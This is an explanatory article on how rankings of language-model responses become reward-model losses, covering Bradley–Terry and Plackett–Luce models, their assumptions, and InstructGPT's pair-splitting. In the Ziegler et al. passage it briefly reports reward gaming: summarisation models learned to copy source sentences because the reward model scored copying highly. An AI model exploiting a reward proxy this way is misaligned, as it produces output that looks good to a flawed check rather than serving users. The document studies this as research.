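# Turning human rankings of several model outputs into a training signal

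## Why ask people to rank several responses, and what has to be done with the ranking?

Preference training methods adjust a language model using human judgements of its answers. Raters read several responses a model has written to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer then trains the model to write more responses like the preferred ones. The best-known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached the public through ChatGPT in 2022.

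Raters often put four or more responses in order from best to worst. Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model's current settings fit the data and that a computer reduces in many small steps. Turning an ordering into a loss requires an assumption about how people rank, and the methods differ mostly in that assumption.

### How preference training works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a three-step pipeline: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. This pipeline is now one stage among several. Fine-tuning on written examples comes before it, and many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

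To collect preferences, the developer samples several responses to each prompt in a set. Sampling the same model twice usually gives two different texts, because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution. Lambert advises taking the responses from the model in training or a closely related one, since writing style differs between models.

Raters judge responses instead of writing better ones because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The preferred response only has to be better than the others shown, and a rater may well be choosing among four wrong answers.

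The developer then fits the reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y), the reward, with higher numbers meaning better responses. In the usual construction, described by Xiao and Zhu (2026) in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a pre-trained language model processes the prompt and response as one text, and a final layer of weights converts the model's internal representation at the last position into the reward. The reward therefore applies to the response as a whole. Although the training data consist of comparisons, the finished reward model scores each response on its own.

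In the last step the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is typically the language model as it was before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimizing too strongly for its scores can make the responses worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the judgements, without a separate reward model.

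### From one comparison to a loss

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have rewards of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1. Xiao and Zhu call the exponential of a response's reward its "worth", so A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1. Worths are convenient because they turn choice probabilities into simple ratios.

The standard model of a single comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

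P(A beats B) = worth(A) / (worth(A) + worth(B))

With the worths above, the rater prefers A to B with probability 4/6, or two thirds. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 4/5. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by worth(A) gives an equivalent form in terms of rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference between the two rewards. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks the response whose perceived reward is higher. The same rater might therefore choose A today and B tomorrow without any change of taste. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly.

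Maximum likelihood means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the judgements the raters actually gave come out as probable as possible. In practice one minimises the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, which for a single comparison gives the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the rater prefers A to B, the loss is −log(2/3), or about 0.41. If the rater prefers B, it is −log(1/3), or about 1.10. The slope of the loss determines how much each judgement changes the rewards. Its size is 1/3 when the rater prefers A, which widens the gap between r(A) and r(B), and 2/3 when the rater prefers B, which narrows it. If A wins two comparisons in three, these changes cancel and the rewards stay the same, because they already predict that rate.

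Lambert stresses that the logarithm must come before the averaging. Suppose A beats B in two of every three comparisons, and a developer maximises the average probability of the verdicts instead of the average log-probability. If p is the model's probability that A wins, the average is (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), which keeps growing until p reaches 1. Training would then widen the gap between the two rewards without limit, as if raters never chose B. The average log-probability, however, is highest when p is two thirds.

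The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so worths of 40, 20 and 10 predict the same choices as worths of 4, 2 and 1. Zeng and colleagues note that the data determine a unique reward function only after someone fixes the reward of one reference response.

A loss that recovers the order of the responses but distorts the gaps between their rewards can still do harm. Under the objective above, the ideal language model gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose that the old model could write only A, B and C, each equally often, and that β is 1. The new model then writes A 57 per cent of the time, B 29 per cent and C 14 per cent. If a faulty reward model gave A a worth of 16 instead of 4, the order would still be right, but the language model would write A 84 per cent of the time.

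### What a rater can report

A comparison of two responses is the simplest kind of feedback, but a developer can ask raters for much more. The table lists the main forms of feedback for K responses to one prompt. The last column shows how many different answers a rater could give when K is 4.

| Form of feedback | What the rater does | Possible answers | With K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Picks the better of two responses | 2 | 2 |
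| Best-only choice | Picks the best of K | K | 4 |
| Top-k ranking | Orders the best k and leaves the rest unordered | K!/(K − k)! | 12 (for k = 2) |
| Full ranking | Orders all K | K! | 24 |
| Ranking with ties | Orders all K and may place some level | no short formula | 75 |
| Separate ratings | Scores each response by itself, say from 1 to 5 | 5 to the power K | 625 |

Best-only choices often come from ordinary use of a product. Lambert gives the example of image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user several pictures and record which one the user selects. Paired comparisons often also record how strongly the annotator prefers one response. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", while some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Most developers use only which response was preferred and ignore how strongly.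 Meta used the strength of preference as a margin in the loss for its Llama 2 models, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

People who rate responses separately do not share a scale. Xiao and Zhu point out that different raters give inconsistent scores to similar responses, and a reward model fitted to absolute scores learns the inconsistency. Judging by the table, separate ratings still look the most informative, and they lead to a very simple loss, the squared difference between the reward and the score.

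Even the setting in which people rate a response seems to affect the rating. In an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored pairs of responses side by side from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the order these scores implied with the order implied by scores given to each response alone. The two orders disagreed in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. Scores can tie, so some of those disagreements may be a tie against a win rather than a reversal. The figure is still too high to treat separate ratings as an easy substitute for a ranking. The researchers attribute the disagreement to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two responses together.

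### Why rankings appeal

Asking people to rank several responses is useful mostly because it takes less reading per comparison. A rater who orders K responses reads the prompt once and each response at least once, and the ranking implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. Raters for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so each task gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. To make 36 comparisons as separate tasks, raters would have to read a prompt 36 times and a response 72 times.

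*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) rates rankings as more informative than pairwise comparisons and about as easy to collect. They may be harder to collect than that, however. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that raters can spend a long time on responses that are nearly alike, and a ranking without ties forces them to decide every such case. The time raters need per judgement is therefore worth measuring.

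The count of 36 pairs also overstates how much information a ranking of nine responses contains, because some comparisons follow from others. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Thirty-six independent comparisons could come out in 2 to the power 36 ways, roughly 69 billion, but nine responses have only 362,880 orderings. A ranking of nine therefore carries at most about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, which is a lot for one task but about half of what the number of pairs suggests.

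According to the survey, a ranking also omits the strength of a preference and the reasons for it. The ordering A, B, C is the same whether A is slightly or far better than B, so a single ranking isn't enough to recover the worths 4, 2 and 1. The gaps between them have to be estimated from how often B ranks above A across many rankings, and converting those frequencies to worths depends on a model of the rater.

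### Why a ranking needs a model of its own

A ranking of K responses is one of K! possible orderings. Maximum likelihood requires a probability for each ordering, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives probabilities only for comparisons between two responses.

Multiplying the pair probabilities does not solve the problem. For A, B and C, the product for the order A, B, C is 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5, or about 36 per cent, but the products for all six orderings add up to only 82 per cent. The missing 18 per cent is the probability of a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Three independent comparisons can produce a cycle, but the form the rater fills in does not allow one. The 18 per cent therefore has to be redistributed among the six orderings, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not determine how.

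The answer depends on how the rater arrives at the ranking. One rater might first pick the best of the three, with probabilities proportional to their worths, and then the better of the remaining two. This produces the order A, B, C in 38 per cent of cases. Another might compare all three pairs, starting again whenever the results form a cycle, which produces the same order in 43 per cent of cases. Both raters have the same worths in mind, and both follow the Bradley–Terry formula when they see only two responses. A developer who observed only the frequencies of the orderings and assumed the wrong procedure would infer the wrong worths.

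Xiao and Zhu present two losses for ranked lists. The first averages the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs that the ranking implies. The second uses the Plackett–Luce model, which assigns a probability to the whole ordering by assuming that the rater repeatedly picks the best remaining response. *RLHF Deciphered* describes splitting rankings into pairs as common practice. This approach is popular partly because code for a pairwise loss already exists.

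### Two senses of aggregation

Researchers use "aggregation" for two operations. The first combines the comparisons inside one ranking, so that "A above B", "A above C" and "B above C" yield a single term in the loss. These comparisons come from one person at one sitting and never contradict each other. The only difficulty is statistical, namely deciding how much weight each comparison should have, given that they overlap.

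A developer can also combine rankings from different raters, which often contradict each other. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, no weighting will make them agree, so someone has to decide whose preferences count and how much. Lambert connects combining rankings with social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Its impossibility theorems show that no method of combining preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

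Developers who fit one reward model to all the raters' data perform both operations at once, usually without saying so. Suppose that two thirds of raters always prefer A to B and one third always prefer B. The fitted worths of A and B are then two to one, exactly as they would be if every rater chose A two times in three. A developer who has kept only one judgement from each rater, and no record of who made it, can't tell the two cases apart.

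## What does the Plackett–Luce model assume about a person who ranks responses?

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining response until only one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its worth divided by the total worth of the responses still available. The psychologist Duncan Luce published the underlying theory of choice in 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett derived the ranking model in 1975. Economists call this model the rank-ordered or exploded logit.

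### Building a ranking from choices

If responses A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, the rater picks A as the best of the three with probability 4/7. B and C remain, with a total worth of 3, so the rater picks B next with probability 2/3, which leaves C in last place. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.381. The same steps give the probabilities of the other five rankings.

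| Ranking | Probability of the choice among three | Probability of the choice between the other two | Probability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 | 4/5 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 | 1/5 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 | 2/3 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0.048 |

A ranks above C in three rankings: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. The probabilities of these rankings add up to 0.80, which equals the 4/5 that the Bradley–Terry model gives for A against C. The probabilities for the other two pairs also match the Bradley–Terry model.

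This agreement is an instance of a general rule. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states that if some items are removed from every ranking, the orders of the remaining items still follow a Plackett–Luce model with the same worths. A developer who discovers that one of five responses broke off in mid-sentence can therefore delete it from the ranking and keep the order of the other four. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) observes that under this model it makes no difference whether a person ranked only the short list or ranked a longer one that somebody later shortened.

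For K responses y1 to yK, in order from best to worst, the general formula is

P(y1, y2, …, yK) = product over i = 1 to K − 1 of worth(yi) / (worth(yi) + … + worth(yK))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. In terms of rewards it is a sum with one term for each choice:

loss = sum over i = 1 to K − 1 of [log(exp r(x, yi) + … + exp r(x, yK)) − r(x, yi)]

The loss for the ranking A, B, C is 0.97, of which 0.56 comes from the choice of A and 0.41 from the choice of B. The loss for the opposite ranking is 3.04. When a person ranks only two responses (K = 2), the loss has a single term, which is the Bradley–Terry loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the Plackett–Luce likelihood to model how a person ranks a language model's outputs.

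Unlike the products of pair probabilities, the probabilities of the six rankings add up to 1, because the probabilities at each step add up to 1 and every sequence of choices ends in a ranking. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, prove that this holds for any rule that assigns probabilities to the individual choices, even one that doesn't use worths. This property saves a lot of computation, because a model without it needs a correction factor that sums over all K! orderings and changes whenever the rewards change.

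### Luce's axiom

The model needs some reason why choices should be proportional to worth. Luce started from an axiom about odds, which Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, write as an equation. For any set S that contains A and B,

P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B})

In words, the odds between two responses do not depend on which others the rater sees. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

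The worths follow from the axiom. Suppose a rater who sees only two responses at a time prefers A to C with odds of 4 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1. By the axiom, the same odds hold when the rater sees all three, so A is four times as likely to be chosen as C, and B twice as likely. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The worth of a response is its odds against a fixed reference response, here C. The argument works for any number of responses, provided the rater never chooses between two of them with complete certainty.

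The axiom also requires the odds of choosing A over B to be 2 to 1 when the rater compares only those two, because they are 2 to 1 within the set of three. If the rater's odds for that pair are actually 3 to 1, no set of worths fits all three pairs.

Luce's axiom concerns one choice at a time. To extend it to a ranking, we must also assume, as *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) does, that successive choices are independent. This means that after ranking A first, the rater chooses between B and C as if A had never been there. A person could obey the axiom when picking a favourite and still violate this second assumption, for instance by ordering the rest carelessly.

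### Noisy impressions

Many people probably sort the responses by overall impression rather than rank them in steps. A random utility model represents each impression as a score plus a random error. The Gumbel errors that produce the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs also produce the Plackett–Luce probabilities for whole rankings.

If the impression of a response is its reward plus such an error, the probability that it falls below some level g is

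exp(−exp(−(g − r))) = exp(−worth × exp(−g))

The probability that the rater's impression of A, with a worth of 4, falls below g is the fourth power of the same probability for C, with a worth of 1. This is also the chance that four independent draws from C's distribution all fall below g, so the impression of A behaves like the highest of four such draws. The impression of B behaves like the higher of two.

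One can think of a lottery in which A holds four tickets, B two and C one, and each ticket carries an independent random number from the same distribution. The highest of the seven numbers belongs to A with probability 4/7. The highest number among B's and C's tickets belongs to B with probability 2/3, wherever A's numbers fall. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.381 for the order A, B, C, as before. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* credits the general result to the psychologist John Yellott, who published it in 1977.

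A rater who sorts once by noisy impressions and a rater who makes a fresh choice at every step thus produce each ranking with the same frequency, so we cannot distinguish them however many rankings we collect. Ragain and Ugander note that with noise distributions other than the Gumbel, sorting and repeated choice give different rankings. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, add that Plackett–Luce is the only known random utility model whose ranking probabilities have a simple formula. Normally distributed errors would be a more obvious assumption, but they require computing integrals. The Gumbel distribution is probably popular more because it is convenient than because of any evidence about raters.

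The noise also sets the unit of the reward. These errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the gap of 1.39 between the rewards of A and C is only slightly larger than a typical error of judgement.

### The link to survival analysis

Medical statisticians have used the same formula for decades to study how long patients survive. David Cox's proportional-hazards model of 1972 describes each patient's hazard, which is the rate at which deaths occur among patients who are still alive. Cox assumed that this hazard is a common baseline, which may change over time, multiplied by a constant that depends on the patient's characteristics. If three patients have constants of 4, 2 and 1, the first dies before the others with probability 4/7, whatever the baseline is. The remaining two have constants of 2 and 1, so the second patient then dies before the third with probability 2/3. Cox estimated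 the constants from the product of such fractions.

Nagpal (2025) points out in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* that this product is the Plackett–Luce likelihood. The two match only if the best response corresponds to the earliest event. Nagpal describes higher utilities as preferable, but his version of Cox's formula puts the lowest utility first, so one of the scales must be reversed.

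The link shows that the noise need not be Gumbel. The baseline cancels, and stretching or squeezing the scale of impressions leaves their order unchanged. The hazards only need to stay in constant proportion along the whole scale. A response that divides opinion breaks this condition. Suppose half of all raters love a joke and the other half hate it, while everyone finds two plain answers about equally acceptable. The joke beats each plain answer half the time, so the pairwise frequencies imply three equal worths. The model then puts the joke in the middle of a third of the rankings, but these raters always rank it first or last.

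Nagpal concludes that reward models and DPO probably misjudge preferences on polarising subjects. He supports this with mathematics and a sketch of overlapping utility curves but no experiment, so the size of the error in real preference data is unknown. Rankings alone do not determine the baseline, but he suggests that a developer who also has absolute scores could estimate it and so recover the whole distribution of perceived quality.

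### How a ranking moves the rewards

During training, each ranking pushes the reward of every response up or down. The slope of the loss with respect to one response's reward is

slope = (sum of the model's probabilities for that response, over all choices in which it was available) − (1 if the rater picked it, 0 if it came last)

Training moves the reward in the direction opposite to the slope. After the ranking A, B, C, the slopes are:

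- for A, 4/7 − 1 = −0.43, so its reward rises;
- for B, 2/7 + 2/3 − 1 = −0.05, so its reward hardly moves;
- for C, 1/7 + 1/3 = 0.48, so its reward falls.

The unlikely ranking C, B, A produces much larger slopes: 1.24 for A, −0.38 for B and −0.86 for C. A response can also lose reward despite beating another. After the ranking B, A, C, the slope for A is 4/7 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.37. A was likely to beat C, so that win counts for less than its loss to B. The slopes for any ranking add up to zero, so a ranking redistributes reward among the responses without changing the total. If the rankings occur with the frequencies in the table, the slopes average to zero for each response and the worths stay at 4, 2 and 1.

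If a prompt has only one ranking, that ranking cannot determine the worths of its responses. *Modelling Time-Varying Rankings with Autoregressive and Score-Driven Dynamics* (2021) repeats a condition that David Hunter proved in 2004. The likelihood has a unique maximum only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has an item that ranks above an item in the other group at least once. A single ranking A, B, C fails this test because nothing ranks above A, so the loss keeps falling as A's reward grows without limit. A reward model can still learn sensible values, since the same network scores the responses to thousands of prompts and cannot fit each ranking separately, but it remains easy to overfit.

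### Stopping after the best few

The rater does not have to rank every response. For a top-k ranking, the loss includes only the terms for the k choices the rater made. Unranked responses still appear in the denominators because the rater could have chosen them but didn't. The probability that a rater picks A as the best of three is 4/7, the sum of the probabilities in the two table rows that begin with A. Ragain and Ugander use this property to combine lists of different lengths, such as those from elections in which voters name as many candidates as they like.

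OpenAI used the best-only case in one of the first applications of RLHF to language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed raters four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. The loss for each judgement was

loss = −log[worth(chosen) / (sum of the four worths)]

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, so that version would have to be maximised. With the minus sign, the formula is a loss. When the four rewards are equal, the slope of this loss is −3/4 with respect to the chosen response's reward and 1/4 with respect to each of the others. Ziegler and his co-authors used four options rather than two to reduce reading, and trained the reward model on each judgement only once to avoid overfitting.

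Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 choices per task, raters preferred the trained model to the original in 88 per cent of comparisons when the goal was a positive tone and in 86 per cent when it was vivid description. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 judgements, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, though the raters liked this. The researchers suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that the reward model therefore learned to score it highly. These results show that best-only choices are enough to train a model towards a simple goal. The experiments did not include a full ranking of the four responses, so we cannot tell how much one would have added.

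### Do lists reveal an absolute scale?

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the Plackett–Luce model's ranking probabilities unchanged. It multiplies all the worths by one factor, which cancels from each choice in a ranking just as it does from a single pair. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also states that the model is invariant to additive constants. This contradicts one reason Roitman (2026) gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* for training on whole lists, which is that pairwise models learn only differences in reward while listwise models learn an absolute scale. Elsewhere in the guide, Roitman writes that a reward model's raw outputs can have an arbitrary scale and offset.

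Perhaps Roitman means the spread of the rewards rather than their level. Rankings do contain information about spread, but so do pairs. Doubling the three rewards turns the worths into 16, 4 and 1, which raises the probability of the ranking A, B, C from 0.381 to 0.610 and the probability that A beats B from two thirds to four fifths. Both models measure the spread relative to the rater's noise. A long list may help to estimate the spread more precisely, but it adds no new kind of information.

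The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 10 to the reward for every answer about cooking and nothing to the reward for any answer about law without changing any ranking's probability. Rankings within prompts therefore cannot establish whether the best answer to one question is better than the worst answer to another. Researchers fix the constant by convention. Zhao and Xia set the reward of one item to zero, Zhu and colleagues require the parameters of a linear reward function to sum to zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescale the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs.

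The choice of constant does not matter for the usual training objective, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the ideal language model's probabilities unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that DPO can use the Plackett–Luce model because such a constant also cancels at every step of the ranking. The arbitrary constant is a problem if a developer compares rewards with a fixed pass mark, for example by discarding every response that scores below zero.

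### Equal care, from the top down

Apart from Luce's axiom, the model assumes that the noise is the same at every step, which is easy to doubt. It means the rater takes as much care over seventh and eighth place as over the winner. Suppose a rater picks the best of three responses, A, B and C, normally, then loses interest and orders the remaining two with errors twice as large. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the rewards, so B now beats C with odds of 1.4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C drops from 0.381 to 0.335. The model has no parameter for waning attention, so fitting it to such rankings makes B and C appear closer in quality than they are.

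Ragain and Ugander compared Plackett–Luce with models in which the other available items can influence each choice, using data on sushi preferences, elections, car races and search results. Plackett–Luce predicted the top entry about as well as the other models but did much worse on the entries that followed. This may be because of fatigue, because the remaining items influence one another, or because the data mix people with different tastes. None of the datasets contains rankings of texts, so the result is only a reason to check the lower places in preference data.

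A developer who distrusts the later choices can give their terms less weight in the loss. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) describes such a weighting for search results, but there the reason is that the usual measures of search quality depend mostly on the first few results.

Finally, the model assumes that the rater works from the top down. Some people surely begin by throwing out the worst response. Ragain and Ugander call this procedure repeated elimination, and *Learning Rank Functionals* builds a reverse Plackett–Luce model on the same idea. Suppose the chance of eliminating a response is proportional to the inverse of its worth, which is 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. The rater discards C first with probability 4/7, and then discards A rather than B with probability 1/3. The ranking B, A, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 1/3, or 0.190, compared with 0.229 for a rater who works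 from the top down.

Ranking from the bottom up swaps the probabilities of B, A, C and A, C, B, and also those of B, C, A and C, A, B. The other two rankings keep the same probabilities. The pairwise frequencies don't change either, and A still ranks above C in 80 per cent of cases, so a developer who looks only at those frequencies will not notice the difference. Fitting different worths can't remove the difference, because the pairwise frequencies fix the ratios between the worths, and with those ratios the two procedures give the same six probabilities only if all the responses are equally good.

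In this example, fitting the ordinary Plackett–Luce model to a very large number of rankings from a bottom-up rater gives worths of about 3.7, 1.85 and 1, instead of 4, 2 and 1. The order is right, but the gaps are a little too small.

### Two responses that are almost the same

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu raised a well-known objection to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In his example, a listener chooses between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then gets a third option, a recording of the same symphony under another conductor. The new recording should mainly reduce the chance that the listener picks the first recording of the symphony, but Luce's axiom requires the chance of picking the Debussy to fall by the same proportion.

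The same thing happens with text. Suppose a rater prefers A to B two times in three, and the list also contains A′, a copy of A with one comma moved. If the rater doesn't care about the comma, B should still rank first one time in three, and A and A′ should each rank first a third of the time. Adding the copy therefore changes the odds of A ranking first rather than B from 2:1 to 1:1. The model does not allow this change. With worths of 4 for A, 4 for A′ and 2 for B, it predicts that B ranks first only one time in five. In the lottery, A′ gets four new tickets, although a rater who overrates A today will overrate A′ just as much.

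*RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences between texts routinely violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) axiom, because almost any message has others that are nearly equivalent. For example, if people are choosing between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" should not make them less likely to choose "dog". Existing RLHF methods nevertheless rely on reward estimates that satisfy the axiom, and the paper warns that this can create incentives to generate undesirable messages. Preference data may well contain near-copies, since developers often draw all the responses on a list from a single model.

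The direction of the error depends on what the rater reports. If the rater only picks the best of A, A′ and B, each wins a third of the time, and the fitted model gives all three the same worth, although A's true worth is twice B's. If the same rater instead gives full rankings, always placing A and A′ next to each other, then whenever one copy comes first, the other always comes second, ahead of B. This counts as strong evidence against B in the fit, and the fitted worth of A is about 2.7 times that of B. When the rater sees the same responses two at a time, worths of 2, 2 and 1 fit every comparison exactly, so the distortion arises only when the copies appear on one list.

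## How is a ranking split into pairs in practice?

Many developers who collect rankings split each one into pairs and train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, rather than fitting a model of whole rankings. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure in detail. Lambert treats the InstructGPT pipeline as the foundational recipe for RLHF, although later recipes use more stages and data.

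### The InstructGPT rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers'. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, of which customers had submitted 26,584 and the contractors had written 6,623.

For each prompt, the rater scored each of the four to nine responses from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the responses. While doing this, raters prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. They could also tie responses, and the researchers encouraged this when two seemed about equally good.

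The researchers dropped the tied pairs before training. A ranking of nine with one tie therefore gives 35 comparisons instead of 36, and the rater's opinion that two responses were about equal has no effect on the rewards. For a ranking without ties, the loss is

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C gives losses of 0.405 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C and 0.223 for A over C. The loss for the ranking is their average, about 0.34.

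Raters on the training team agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. To test whether a reward model would work for new people, the researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained a model on data from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted preferences with 72.4 per cent accuracy for raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent for held-out raters. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the team shared, though the team was small and worked for one company.

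A reward model with an accuracy of 72.4 per cent may still have room to improve, even though raters agree with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. Suppose all raters have the same choice probabilities and differ only by chance. If every comparison is equally hard, raters must pick the more popular response 83.6 per cent of the time to produce that level of agreement (0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726), so a perfect reward model would score 83.6 per cent. If instead some comparisons are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, a perfect model would score only 72.6 per cent. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether splitting the rankings into pairs lost anything.

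### Why shuffling the pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained on them as if each had come from a separate task, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. It fitted the training comparisons well but predicted new ones badly.

They attribute this to repetition. In a ranking of nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs across different batches (a batch is the set of examples processed before each change to the model's parameters), so the same text can contribute to eight separate changes in one pass through the data. That is rather like training on the text for eight passes, and this reward model already tended to overfit after one pass.

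Suppose a short story, A, ranks first of nine. The first update involving A raises its reward, partly through qualities that other good stories share and partly through details specific to A, such as a character's name. In later pairs, the model can rank A correctly from the name alone, and every further update strengthens this shortcut, which doesn't help the model score new stories.

The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. The model scores the nine responses once, and the computer calculates the 36 pair losses from those rewards and updates the parameters once. The eight comparisons involving A combine into one push on its reward, calculated before the model has learned anything from the ranking. They report that the model no longer overfitted and that validation accuracy was much better, but they don't say by how much. Each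 batch held 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 comparisons.

A second pass over the data quickly made the model worse, while changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50 per cent made little difference. This also supports the researchers' explanation. However, grouping the pairs also reduces the number of updates per pass if each batch then contains more comparisons, and the researchers did not test that effect separately.

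Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had the same problem at Tencent and solved it the same way. They had nine responses per prompt, but a language model, GPT-3.5, judged them two at a time, so its verdicts did not have to form a consistent ranking. Repeated texts may therefore be enough to cause overfitting even when no comparison strictly follows from the others, although GPT-3.5's verdicts on overlapping pairs were probably far from independent.

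Another remedy is to discard some of the pairs. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses derived from the scientists' own papers, and converted the ratings into pairs. A reward model trained on all the pairs reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy on the training data but less than 60 per cent on test data. The researchers attributed this gap to pairs that could be deduced from others, and kept only the four comparisons between hypotheses adjacent in the ranking.

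That experiment doesn't settle the cause, because dropping six of the ten pairs also reduces the number of times each hypothesis appears from four to one or two. Repetition would explain the result equally well. The test set also left out deducible pairs. Neighbours are usually closer in quality than the first and last items on a list, so some of the gap between 90 and 60 per cent may come from harder test questions. Keeping only some of the pairs can also bias the rewards, depending on how the developer selects them.

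### Nine forward passes instead of 72

Keeping the pairs together also saves a lot of computation. Most of the computation is in the forward pass, which runs a prompt and response through the network to obtain a reward. Comparing two rewards afterwards takes almost no computation.

If every pair is a separate example, each one needs two forward passes, one per response. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), which trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on AI feedback, a batch of 512 pairs contained 1,024 responses. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, which would need 72 passes if separated, compared with nine if kept together. Ouyang and colleagues count one pass per pair, which would give 36, but that treats the two responses in a pair as one pass.

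| Responses ranked | Pairs | Forward passes with separate pairs | Forward passes with pairs together | Most information in the ranking, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 9 | 18.5 |

Grouping the pairs from a ranking of K responses reduces computation by a factor of K − 1. In the main text of the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues mention only computational efficiency as the reason for grouping. Grouping also uses more memory, because a batch of 64 rankings can contain 576 responses, and the computer needs the intermediate results for all of them to make a single update.

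### How much evidence is in 36 pairs?

The last column of the table is log2(K!), measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of four outputs carries at most 0.76 bits per pair on average, and a ranking of nine carries at most 0.51.

In a ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours imply the other 28. But we can't ask the rater only those eight questions, because we don't know which responses are neighbours until we have the ranking. Sorting nine responses with yes-or-no questions takes at least 19 questions in the worst case.

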